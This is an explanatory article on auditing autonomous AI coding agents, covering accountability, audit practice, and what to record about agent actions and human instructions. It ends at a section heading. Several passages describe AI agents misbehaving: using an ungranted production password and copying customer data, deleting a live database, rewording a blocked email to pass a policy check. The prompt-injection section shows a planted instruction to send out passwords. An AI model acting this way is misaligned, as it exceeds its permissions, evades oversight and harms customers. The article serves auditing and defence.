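# Auditing autonomous AI agents in production: recording what agents do and what people tell them

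## What accountability, auditability and a two-sided record mean

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a code repository or a cloud service. Companies now use agents to write code, change infrastructure and release software with little supervision. Much of this work touches production systems, the live software and data that customers or staff depend on. Auditing an agent means using stored evidence to work out what the agent did, whether it had permission, and who has to answer for the result. Because an agent acts on what people tell it, the evidence also has to include what they said.

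Suppose some payments time out at an online furniture shop's checkout. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the timeouts and release the fix the same day. The agent searches the code, adds a step that resends a payment request when no reply arrives, runs the tests, which pass, and asks for permission to release the change. A colleague clicks "approve". That night the payment company's servers are slow to reply, the shop's software resends requests that had already gone through, and a customer pays four times for one sofa and overdraws her account. A file in the shop's repository contains a rule that nobody may change payment code without a review by the payments team, but the team did not review this change.

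An auditor who takes up the customer's complaint has to answer at least these questions:

- What did the agent read, change and run, in what order, and what came back at each step?
- What exactly did the engineer ask for, and had the agent loaded the rule about payment code when it made the change?
- What did the colleague have on screen when approving the release: the changed code, a summary written by the agent, or just a button?
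- Did the agent and the colleague each have the authority to do what they did?
- Who owes the customer an explanation and her money?
- Could anyone have edited the evidence since?

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from a similar case, in which an office agent sends an email on a person's behalf and the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. They say an auditor needs to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They judge that most deployed agent systems cannot support a confident answer to any of these questions. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of agent activity, adds the need to prove to third parties what happened. The sofa customer would need such proof because they have no particular reason to trust the shop's own logs.

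An auditor could not answer the questions about the engineer's wording and the colleague's screen from a log of the agent's tool calls, however detailed, because both questions are about people.

### How a coding agent works

A chat assistant replies with text, which the user must then apply. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and makes changes itself while the user watches, redirects it or walks away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, makes this distinction in its documentation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In the shop's case, that meant searching for the payment code, editing it and running the tests. A session is one run of an agent on a task, from first instruction to last action. Some researchers call it a "trajectory".

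The model itself only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, gives it access to files and a command line, loads its stored memory, checks permissions and repeatedly prompts it for the next step. When the model outputs a request to run the tests, the harness runs them and feeds the result back. Because the harness handles every action, it is the obvious place to record them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, also treat it as the layer where an organisation's decisions about authority take effect or turn out to be missing. Many models also produce text while working out what to do. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and an organisation may or may not keep it.

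The requester is the person who gives the agent its task, here the engineer. Requesters rarely spell everything out, because standing instructions apply to every session. These may be in a system prompt, which is text that the harness gives the model before the user's request, or in an instruction file in the repository, typically named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The presence of an instruction file doesn't prove that the model received its contents. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude cannot read AGENTS.md in some sessions, and advises developers to import it from a CLAUDE.md file. The shop's payment rule could therefore have been in the repository without reaching the model.

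Agents also pause for permission prompts, in which they show a proposed action and wait for someone to allow or refuse it. The approver is the person who permits a particular action or accepts a finished change. OpenAI splits the controls on its coding agent, Codex, into a sandbox mode, which fixes what the agent can technically do (where it can write files, whether it can reach the network), and an approval policy, which fixes when it must ask first. The policy can range from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking. OpenAI also lets users send eligible prompts to a reviewer agent instead of a person. An entry marked "approved" may therefore have no human decision behind it, or only the decision of whoever chose the setting months earlier.

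Two organisations are involved in the session. The deployer, here the shop, runs the agent on its own systems. The provider supplies the model or the agent product.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

People use "accountability" to mean many things. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, whose author counted 113 distinct conceptions of it. Much of the writing on AI relies on the definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a manager, a customer, an auditor,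 a regulator or a court.

The definition has three requirements: an account, a judgment and a possible consequence. Each is stricter than it looks.

The actor must give the account to a particular forum. Bovens therefore does not count transparency as accountability. If the shop published all its logs on a website, it would be transparent, but nobody in particular would have to read them.

When judging conduct, the forum can doubt the account, ask for more information and dispute whether the conduct was legitimate. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) observes that proposals for accountable AI tend to focus on the request for information and the reply, and often leave out this debate.

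Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, debating and judging are enough. Bovens includes consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum may reward an actor, and because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be effective in getting people redress. Kun agrees that there is no accountability without sanction, and adds that for AI the judgment should lead to changes in the system. Cranefield and Oren report a broader list of remedies from work on public services, including correcting the error, guaranteeing that it will not happen again, and compensating the person harmed, which the sofa customer would presumably prefer to a reprimand for the engineer.

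*LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, explicitly includes the standards against which the forum judges, which Bovens's wording leaves implicit. The forum's need for these standards is much of the reason to record instructions. Without a record of the engineer's request and the payment rule, a forum looking at the shop's code change could not tell whether the agent had disobeyed an instruction, followed a bad one or never received one.

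The forum can be someone other than the person who delegated the work. Courts and professional associations judge people who never worked for them, so *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) separates the principal, who delegates, from the forum, which asks for justification. The engineer is the agent's principal, and she can also act as a forum by reading the change and rejecting it. The customer, the customer's bank and the engineer's manager may also want an account, and each will ask for different things.

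Accountability also differs from control, which is broader. Orders, budgets and laws steer conduct in advance, but Bovens does not count them as accountability in themselves because nobody has to explain anything to anyone. A permission prompt is a control, and it becomes a matter of accountability when someone later has to explain why they clicked "approve".

All of this describes accountability as a mechanism. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* contrasts this with accountability as a virtue, where "accountable" is a term of praise for an official or organisation that behaves well. A vendor who calls an agent accountable may mean only that it behaves well.

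### Auditability, auditing and monitoring

A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to check its behaviour afterwards. Auditing is the work of checking, and even a diligent auditor can fail if the record is poor. Suppose the shop requires a person's approval before every release, but its log has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues point out that the auditor then cannot return a verdict of "complied" or "violated". Logging more events without that field would not help. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet to support a defensible verdict, including that the auditor can recover the agent's actions and trust that nobody has altered the evidence.

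Nian and colleagues use "accountability" more loosely than Bovens does. For them, it is the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and it becomes achievable once an auditor can do both from the record alone, even if no forum acts on the finding. Under this definition, a good enough log would produce accountability more or less automatically, which would largely settle whether recording people and agents makes either of them answerable. Bovens's definition is better for testing that claim because it allows for the possibility that recording them does not make them answerable.

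Their central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, also needs a qualification under Bovens's definition. He notes that a forum can hold an organisation to account for a collective outcome without establishing which individual did what. A court could order the shop to refund the customer without learning whether the engineer, the colleague or the agent was at fault. Auditability becomes indispensable when the forum wants to examine what happened inside the organisation and treat the people there fairly.

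Monitoring for faults differs from all of these. Engineers watch error rates, response times and crashes to see whether a running system is healthy now. In the furniture shop, monitoring might well have shown fewer timeouts and more successful payments while the double charges piled up. An auditor asks what an agent did and whether it had permission, and may do so months later. Monitoring and auditing can use the same data, though. OpenAI, describing its own use of Codex, says security teams' needs include both control over what agents can access and telemetry (automatically collected operating data) that helps explain what the agents did.

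### The two-sided record and mutual accountability

An action record stores what the agent read, called, changed and got back. An instruction record stores what people told the agent, including tasks, standing instructions, permissions and approvals. A two-sided record links them, so an auditor can trace any action back to what people said. The links follow the delegation chain, the sequence of people, agents and services through which authority for an action passed.

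*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) comes close to this design. It proposes "decision journals" that hold the agent's execution context, reasoning traces, policy conditions, input sources and resulting actions. It would also record human approvals, overrides and corrections, but these all respond to something the agent did or proposed. An instruction record also needs the original request, since the sofa customer's trouble may have begun with an engineer who wanted the fix released the same day.

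Some people hope that a two-sided record will make people and agents accountable to each other. "Mutual accountability" has no settled meaning here, and related phrases are used in different ways. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI assistants should hold their users to norms of behaviour, for example by adopting a cooler tone with an abusive user or refusing to help a student cheat. This makes the agent the forum, the party that holds others to account. Cranefield and Oren imagine software agents that give accounts and also demand them from one another and from people.

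Here the phrase has a more modest meaning, in two parts. First, people answer for what they instructed, permitted and approved. Second, someone answers for the agent's conduct. The deployer corrects or restricts the agent, for example by withdrawing its access to payment code, and the people and organisations that supply and run it explain its conduct and bear the costs. This definition does not require the agent to understand blame, and it leaves open whether an agent can itself be held to account.

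The phrase "to each other" is therefore slightly misleading, because much of the judging falls to somebody else. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies Bovens's definition to agentic AI and adopts a reading in which several actors, including developers and users, answer to several kinds of forum. Bovens describes a similar arrangement in parliamentary government. Voters delegate to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Each group answers to the one that delegated to it, so everyone in the middle is both an actor and a forum. The engineer is also in the middle, because she can judge the agent's work and her manager can judge how she instructed it.

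Even a perfect two-sided record meets only the first of Bovens's three requirements, that there be an account. It supplies the facts, though the engineer would still have to explain her hurry. Somebody must then question the people involved and reach a judgment, and that judgment must be able to have consequences. Shi and DiFranzo regard a log as possible evidence within an accountability procedure, never as the procedure itself. They also fear that good visibility can replace accountability by leaving users to check an agent's work when it is too late to intervene. In 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, they found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37, independent checking in 4, recovery from errors in 2, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in 1. They picked documents rich in technical detail, not a representative sample, and counted only what was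 public, so some of the missing controls may exist unpublished. Their counts don't show whether a fuller record would make judgment and consequences more likely.

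## How auditing an agent differs from auditing conventional software

If a person had written the furniture shop's payment fix, an auditor would have a well-established procedure to follow, one much older than coding agents. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) contains a detailed version for audits of federal agencies. The shop doesn't have to follow the manual, but a commercial auditor would look for much the same evidence.

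### How an auditor tests a conventional change

GAO expects an organisation to authorise, document, test and independently review changes to its software. For the payment fix, the auditor would look for:

- a request that someone with authority approved before the coding started, and that the auditor can match to the code
- a named author
- a different person who reviewed the change
- test results, including what the team did about any failures
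- a log of the release, with the name of the person who put the change into production

The auditor wants several names because of separation of duties. GAO holds that different people should authorise, program, test and release a change. Programmers in particular should not be able to move code into production or access the software and data there. A careless or dishonest programmer then cannot harm customers alone. An organisation too small to split the duties can use substitutes, such as having a supervisor review the work. In an emergency, staff can release a change and put it through the usual testing, review and approval shortly afterwards.

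Auditors ask staff how they work, watch them, inspect documents and repeat some of the checks themselves. GAO does not accept staff's answers alone as sufficient evidence. If there are too many changes to inspect, the auditor confirms that the list of changes is complete, draws a sample and checks each sampled change against the evidence. A release without an approval counts as a deviation. The auditor is testing whether the controls that should catch bugs were working, not looking for the bugs themselves.

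All of this assumes that people write software. GAO describes source code as "written by a programmer". When an agent writes the software, the organization can have every document on the auditor's list and still be unable to explain what happened.

### The author, the request and the reviewer

An agent often works through an engineer's own account, so the version history may carry the engineer's name on code they have never read. Other data may not show who wrote it either. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) introduced a recording tool for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot because existing tools could not reliably separate an agent's edits from a person's.

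The person named in the version history may still be the right one to hold responsible. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they treat the agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent and make the user responsible for the output, however much the agent did unprompted. But a contract that makes an engineer responsible isn't evidence of what she did or knew, so an auditor needs to treat these as separate questions.

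The request is also harder to find. An auditor of conventional software compares the code with a ticket or a specification. With an agent, the shop's ticket might contain only the words "checkout timeouts", while the engineer typed her real instructions, including the demand for a release the same day, into a conversation with the agent. That conversation is usually stored outside the repository. Dick and colleagues built a tool that exports the chat history along with snapshots of the agent's edits. It stores an identifier with each snapshot so that a researcher can match the edit to the prompt that led to it.

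A trial of the tool with 18 computer science students produced valid data from 16. Even among those, one group's data had a gap because the agent changed files through the command line instead of the editor the tool was monitoring. An agent with a command line has many ways to change a file, so a recorder that monitors only one of them will miss some changes.

When an engineer asks an agent for a change and then reviews and accepts the code it writes, an auditor should not count her as an independent reviewer. She didn't write the code and can catch the agent's slips, but she is poorly placed to catch a mistake in her own request, and she wants the change released quickly. Separation of duties should protect the organization against both problems.

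Open-source projects already show how little review code changes can get. Developers usually propose changes as pull requests, which are sets of edits that others can discuss before someone merges them into the main code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code submitted 67.5% of them, and their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than core members' changes.

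*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, when the study detected no AI pull requests, so agents probably don't explain the whole difference.

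### Review at a company that doubled its output

Open-source maintainers have no auditor to satisfy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from inside a company, a mid-sized business-software firm. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

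To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools. To account for other changes at the firm, they also tracked developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. This is a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because developers started at different times. Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

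The review figures matter more to an auditor. By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share that people approved without a comment stayed at about half. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

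Percentages understate the increase in unreviewed pull requests because the total number was growing too. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. If the later volume was 310, about 99 had none, roughly nine times as many. On the same scale, commented reviews rose from 39 to about 65, so people at the firm were reviewing more than before, but the agents' output grew faster.

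An auditor who checks only whether a second person approved each change would pass every change approved without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and had nothing to add, but the auditor cannot tell which from the approval alone.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. Human review may never have caught much, or the damage may take longer to appear. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they do not include defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

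AI-labelled changes were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The review trends come from one company that was enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limit on spending on them, so other firms may see a smaller shift. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review as well as output, decide in advance which changes can be released without human review, and monitor which code people have stopped reading.

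### When the agent also writes the tests and the description

Separating the tester from the programmer helps because a programmer who misunderstands a problem tends to build the misunderstanding into the tests. The shop's agent assumed that a payment had failed whenever no reply arrived. It could have written a test in which a simulated payment company never replies, and checked that the shop sends the request again. That test would pass without revealing the double charge, which would show up only in a test where the company charges the card and replies late.

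GAO already asks for test data that represent the conditions likely in production. With an agent, the auditor should also find out who chose the tests and whether the agent could edit them after a failure.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a near miss of this sort. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit described AI-written code that looked valid but relied on wrong assumptions about the firm's systems. He said the code might have passed a quick review and would have brought down the production database.

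The reviewer may also depend on the agent's description of the change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises the concern that reviewers rely on these descriptions to learn what a change is for, even though generative AI can produce false statements. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' descriptions with their edits and found consistently high similarity in meaning, so gross mismatches are probably exceptions that software could flag. But a description can match the code and still leave out something important. "Resends payment requests when no reply arrives" would accurately describe the shop's fix, but a hurried colleague could read it without realizing that customers might be charged twice.

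### Running the work again

Auditors repeat a check to see whether they get the same result, and with conventional software they usually do. An engineer who runs the same version of the shop's checkout code with the same order and the same late reply can reproduce the double charge as often as she likes.

An auditor cannot count on reproducing the session in which an agent wrote a piece of code. A language model produces text in small pieces, and the software running it usually picks each piece by a weighted random draw. Turning off the randomness helps, but tiny differences in how busy servers do the arithmetic can still change a word. The agent's environment also changes as files move, websites update and engineers merge their work.

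Each difference affects what the agent sees next, so differences build up. If each step had an independent 99% chance of matching the original, a 50-step session would match completely about 60% of the time and a 200-step session about 13% of the time.

An auditor can replay the stored session by stepping through the model's recorded outputs and tool call results, without calling the model or touching any live system. This shows what happened only as far as it was recorded. If the harness did not save a command's output, running the command again later may not reproduce it.

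Auditors can also use fresh runs to learn how the agent tends to behave. Suppose the auditor restores the repository to its earlier state in a sealed test environment and runs the payment task 100 times with the rule about payment code loaded, then 100 times without it. If the agent asks for the payments team's review in 95 of the first set and 4 of the second, the missing rule probably mattered. The fresh runs don't prove that the rule was missing during the original run. They also require the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn, and an environment close enough to the original.

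Interviews are also less reliable with agents. The auditor can ask the engineer why she was in a hurry, and she may remember. An agent asked a week later bases its explanation on whatever text it receives then, which may not include the original session. Its answer could be a useful lead, but the auditor would have to check it against the record, as with any interview.

Long agent sessions are slow to audit. In *Own the Outer Loop*, a conference talk for software engineers, Osmani (2026) warns that the record will not contain every decision an agent makes over several hours, and that reconstructing the chain of decisions could take people hundreds or even thousands of hours. This is a practitioner's judgement without measurements to support it, but before a session starts, an auditor should still settle which decisions need a record.

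### Behaviour that changes without a code change

If the shop's checkout starts behaving differently, an engineer looks for what changed recently. Organisations keep lists of the components whose changes they control, and auditors call these components configuration items. GAO's list includes design specifications, source code, test fixtures and documentation. The list does not name AI models or prompts, although GAO allows for new items as a system develops.

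For an agent, models and prompts belong on the list. If a provider replaces the model or a manager deletes one line of the instruction file, the agent may handle the next payment task differently, even though nobody has changed the shop's code. An instruction file in the repository has a version history, but a provider may change the system prompt it maintains without the shop knowing.

The firm that He and colleagues studied had detailed usage logs, but these did not record which model a developer used. Three important models came out during the study. The researchers found a jump in output after each release, but they found an equally large jump when they tested an invented release date in a month with no launch. Better logs would probably not have fixed that comparison, because developers were also using the tools more and more over the same months. Auditors often only need to find the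 changes made with a model that turned out to have a dangerous habit, which requires storing the model version with each session.

Text that the agent reads can also change its behaviour. The model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Suppose someone submits a fault report to the shop with a line telling any AI tool to copy the shop's passwords to an outside address. An agent investigating the report might obey. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection.

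Conventional programs have a related weakness: an attacker can type commands into a web form. Programmers can usually fix this by making the program treat the input strictly as data, but no equally dependable fix exists for language models. An auditor therefore needs the text the agent read as well as the instructions people gave it. Without that text, the auditor could mistake an agent that followed a stranger's orders for one that ignored its own instructions.

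### Correct code, unacceptable conduct

An auditor of an AI agent checks both the code and how the agent produced it. The auditor asks whether the change is correct, safe and what the requester wanted, and reviews what the agent opened, which credentials it used, which commands it ran and whether it kept to the task. When a human programmer makes the change, auditors rarely review every keystroke. They rely on access limits and on the fact that employees can lose their jobs.

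Suppose the shop asks its agent to find out why delivery dates appear a day early for some customers abroad. The agent cannot reproduce the fault with the test data. It finds a password for the production database in an old settings file, copies 40,000 real orders onto the test machine and discovers a time-zone error. It corrects one line, checks that the tests pass and deletes the copy. The correction is right, and an experienced colleague approves it after reading it carefully.

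The documents a conventional auditor would check are all in order, but the agent used a password that nobody had given it for this task and put customers' names and addresses on a machine with weaker protection. The finished code contains no trace of either action, so an auditor would learn of them only from a record of what the agent did, or perhaps from the database's access log if the shop keeps one.

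Real failures of conduct can be much more obvious. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a new website with Claude Code when he realised that it was destroying the site's live systems, including a database with years of course material. According to Nolan, a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and it erased the production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent, and that letting it make and execute changes from start to finish had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

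The agent's commands did the damage, so reading the website's code would not have revealed the problem. The old rule that whoever writes a change should not also control production would have helped, because the agent would have had to stop before it reached the live database.

Disputes over blame also depend on what people and agents did. Nolan describes press reports that an internal Amazon document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one incident involved AI and attributed it to a user's error, which the company's systems had allowed to spread too far. Both accounts could be true of the same outage if a person gave an agent too much access and the agent then made a harmful change. To find out, an outsider would need the agent's instructions and permissions as well as the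 code.

An agent can also stay within its permissions, follow every instruction and still write a bug. Better tests would help with the bug, whereas the delivery-date agent should have less access to passwords. An audit that gives only one overall verdict would leave the shop unsure what to fix.

### What a sample can find

Auditors seldom inspect everything. For a control that operates once a week, GAO suggests testing 5 to 9 of the year's 52 instances. For larger populations, it calls for random samples whose size depends on how many failures the auditor expects, how many are tolerable, and how confident the auditor wants to be.

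If a fraction *p* of a large set of changes is bad, a randomly chosen change is good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen changes are all good with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one bad change among them is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the changes are bad and the auditor inspects 25, the chance of finding at least one bad change is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor must inspect at least 299 changes, the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is 0.05 or less.

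| Share of changes that are bad | Chance that a sample of 25 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 93% | 29 |
| 5% | 72% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2,995 |

A sample of 25 will usually reveal a control that staff skip one time in ten, but it will probably miss the rare session in which an agent copies a customer database.

The formula does not include the total number of changes. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, 299 clean results support the same conclusion about the rate of bad changes whether the company made 5,000 changes or 15,000. A company that triples its output therefore does not have to triple its sample to estimate that rate, but it will have three times as many bad changes in production if the rate stays the same.

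The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every bad change they inspect. If they miss half, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 299 drops from 95% to about 78%, and they would need to inspect 598 changes to restore it to 95%. Silent approvals are a reason to doubt that reviewers catch much more than half. Auditors who inspect only code also cannot see bad conduct.

Agents' mistakes may also come in clusters. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in a month, of which 10 are bad, and all 10 are among the 50 that followed a careless edit to the instruction file. A random sample of 25 changes from the whole month would have about a 22% chance of including a bad one, while a random sample of 25 from those 50 would almost certainly include one. An auditor can only sample from those 50 if the organization has recorded which version of the instruction file each session used.

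This fits existing audit practice. GAO asks auditors to consider dividing a population into similar groups when several units or locations perform the same control. Auditors can also group by model version, instruction file and level of access. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for audits of companies' controls over financial reporting, requires more audit attention where the risk of a serious weakness is greater. The shop could review every payment change and every session that touched production, then add a random sample of the rest, which can reveal problems in places nobody thought risky.

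Software can also test a whole population, as GAO notes, if the organisation gives the auditor access to the data. It can check that every release has a matching request and an approver other than the requester. People's time is best spent on questions that usually take more judgement, such as whether the request was sensible or whether the agent had a good reason to open a particular file. AI models can help with some of the reading these questions require.

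### What stays the same

Much of the conventional audit still applies to agents. Someone has to authorise changes, test results matter, and test systems should be separate from production. The auditor must make sure that the list of changes is complete before sampling from it, and an emergency release needs a proper review afterwards. A lone developer with an agent is in much the same position as the small organisations for which GAO allows substitute controls, and could ask an outside colleague to review risky changes or check the logs.

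Existing audit criteria also accommodate agents better than the definition of source code suggests. To assess whether a control worked, GAO asks who applied it "or by what means" and, if a person did, whether they had the authority and competence. These questions can also reveal that an approval was automatic when it looks like a colleague's decision.

| Conventional check | Why it weakens | What replaces it |
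| --- | --- | --- |
| Named author | The agent may use a person's account | A separate identity for the agent, linked to the requester |
| Authorised request | Much of the intent is in prompts outside the repository | The full instructions, linked to the change |
| Different reviewer | The requester may be the only reviewer, or software may approve | Review of risky changes by someone who did not set the task |
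| Test results and description | One agent may write both, along with the code | Tests from another source that the agent cannot edit |
| Repeating the work | The same prompt can lead to different actions | Replay of the stored session, and repeated trial runs to measure tendencies |
| Log of code changes | A new model, an edited instruction or text the agent reads can change its behaviour | Model and instruction versions for each session, and the text it read |
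| Restricted access to production | The agent may inherit an engineer's access | The same limits on the agent, and a review of its actions |
| Small sample of changes | Rare or clustered failures escape it | Automatic checks on every change, larger random samples and extra review where the risk is high |

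## What to record about the agent and about the people instructing it

An auditor can make those replacement checks only if someone stored the right facts while the agent was working. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that is missing from every entry and left no trace elsewhere. An organisation therefore has to choose what to record before it knows what will go wrong.

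### The agent's side

For each session, the action record should contain:

- the model and its exact version, the version of the harness, and the settings
- every tool call, with its full arguments and result
- what the agent read, where it came from and which version it was
- errors, retries and blocked attempts
- hand-offs to other agents, including the task as the first agent worded it
- effects on other systems, such as the rows the agent deleted or the version it released

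A log should include the arguments of each tool call, because an auditor can't tell from the entry "queried the customer database at 14:02" whether the agent looked up one order or copied all of them.

Blocked attempts are easy to leave out of a log because the action was never completed. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent revises the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log included only the second attempt, it would show an ordinary approved email, and an auditor could not tell whether the agent had fixed the problem or reworded the message to get it past the check.

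A tool's reply can also differ from what the tool did. A command may return "accepted" and fail a minute later, or delete more than anyone expected. Where possible, the shop should record effects using data from the system that changed, such as the database's own count of deleted rows, instead of the agent's closing summary.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable logging component that writes one entry before an action and another when the action finishes or fails. If the action crashes the agent, the first entry remains.

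### The people's side

The instruction record should contain:

- the task in the requester's own words, with any attachments
- later corrections, and answers to the agent's questions
- the standing instructions in force, as the model received them
- permissions: what the agent could do without asking, who allowed it and until when
- approvals and refusals: who decided, when, about which action and with what on screen
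- overrides, such as stopping the agent, undoing its work or letting it past a rule

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* also recommends recording an agent's objectives, constraints, permissions, settings and governing policies when it starts, because they establish what the agent is authorized to do. The paper illustrates this with an email agent but does not test it in production.

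The log should include the requester's exact words, because a summary contains someone's interpretation. If the engineer writes "delete the old baskets" and the log reads "requester asked for removal of baskets older than 30 days", the log presents the agent's guess about the cutoff as her instruction. The shop should also save the standing instructions that the harness sent to the model, since the model may not have received the file in the repository.

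For each approval, the shop needs a copy of what the approver saw. Someone who clicked "yes" under "Remove stale baskets?" made a different decision from someone who saw the full command and a count of 212,000 baskets, but the log may record both as "approved". The entry should also show whether the answer came from a person, a setting or a reviewer agent.

Every entry, whether it records the agent or a person instructing it, needs an identifier, a session, a time and links to the entries that led to it. Without links, the auditor has to infer causes from the order of events, which becomes guesswork when one engineer is running several agents at once.

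### A deletion and a release in ten records

Suppose the furniture shop's database is full of baskets that customers filled and abandoned, and they are slowing down the checkout. An engineer asks the agent to delete the old ones and release a job that will keep clearing them. One of the shop's standing instructions is "no production deletion without prior approval". A two-sided record of the session might look like this:

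| No. | Time | Side | Content | Follows from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:00 | Both | Session starts. Model and harness versions; full text of the standing instructions sent to the model; permission to read production but not to change it without asking | – |
| 2 | 09:01 | People | Engineer: "Old baskets are slowing down checkout. Delete them and release a job that does it every night." | 1 |
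| 3 | 09:04 | Agent | Counts 640,000 baskets in production, 212,000 of them more than a year old | 2 |
| 4 | 09:06 | Agent | Tries to delete production baskets older than 30 days; the harness blocks the command because nobody has approved it | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 09:08 | People | Engineer: "Not 30 days, people come back after months. Make it a year." | 4 |
| 6 | 09:15 | People | Database administrator approves one deletion, with the exact command, the word "production" and the count of 212,000 on screen | 5 |
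| 7 | 09:16 | Agent | Runs the command on production; the database reports 212,000 deleted rows | 6 |
| 8 | 09:40 | Agent | Writes the nightly job; one test fails, the agent corrects the job, and all tests pass | 2, 5 |
| 9 | 10:10 | People | Colleague approves the release, with the changed code and test results on screen | 8 |
| 10 | 10:12 | Agent | Releases the job to production and stores its version number | 9 |

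A program can test the rule about deletions. It searches for deletion commands aimed at production and finds records 4 and 7. The harness blocked the command in record 4, so nothing was deleted. The program then follows the link from record 7 to record 6. It checks that the administrator said yes, that the command she approved is the command the agent ran, and that she approved it before the agent ran it. All three hold, so the verdict is "complied".

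The nightly job is a harder case because it will delete production data every night without requesting approval. If "deletion" includes deletions by software that an agent released, the colleague's approval in record 9 would have to cover all of them. The shop needs to decide whether the rule covers such deletions before a program can apply it.

### Why a missing field can make a rule undecidable

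Suppose the shop's logging software has no field for approvals. Record 6 disappears, and record 7 no longer links to it. The auditor still knows exactly what the agent deleted and when, but not whether the administrator approved the command at 09:15 or someone switched off the block then without any approval. The agent complied with the rule in the first case and broke it in the second, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict.

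The shop could store ten thousand further tool calls, each with perfect arguments and results, and both histories would still fit.

Nian and colleagues prove this as a general proposition. Let π be a rule, *F* the set of fields needed to decide it, and *L* the record. If some field in *F* is absent from every entry that could bear on the rule, then π(*L*) = ⊥ (undecidable). This is because deciding the rule requires every field in *F*, and combining entries cannot supply a field that none of them contains. They admit that the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule, but it is useful when designing a log. The shop can list the fields an auditor would need for each of its rules and check that the logging software stores them.

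A field recorded as "none" is different from a missing field. If the software always stores the approval for a deletion, and record 7 contains "approval: none", the verdict is "violated". Logging software should therefore write "none" instead of leaving the field out.

The proposition covers only what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a program can check from fields. It cannot settle whether "old baskets" could reasonably have meant baskets older than 30 days, which someone has to judge by reading the engineer's words.

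### Measuring how good a record is

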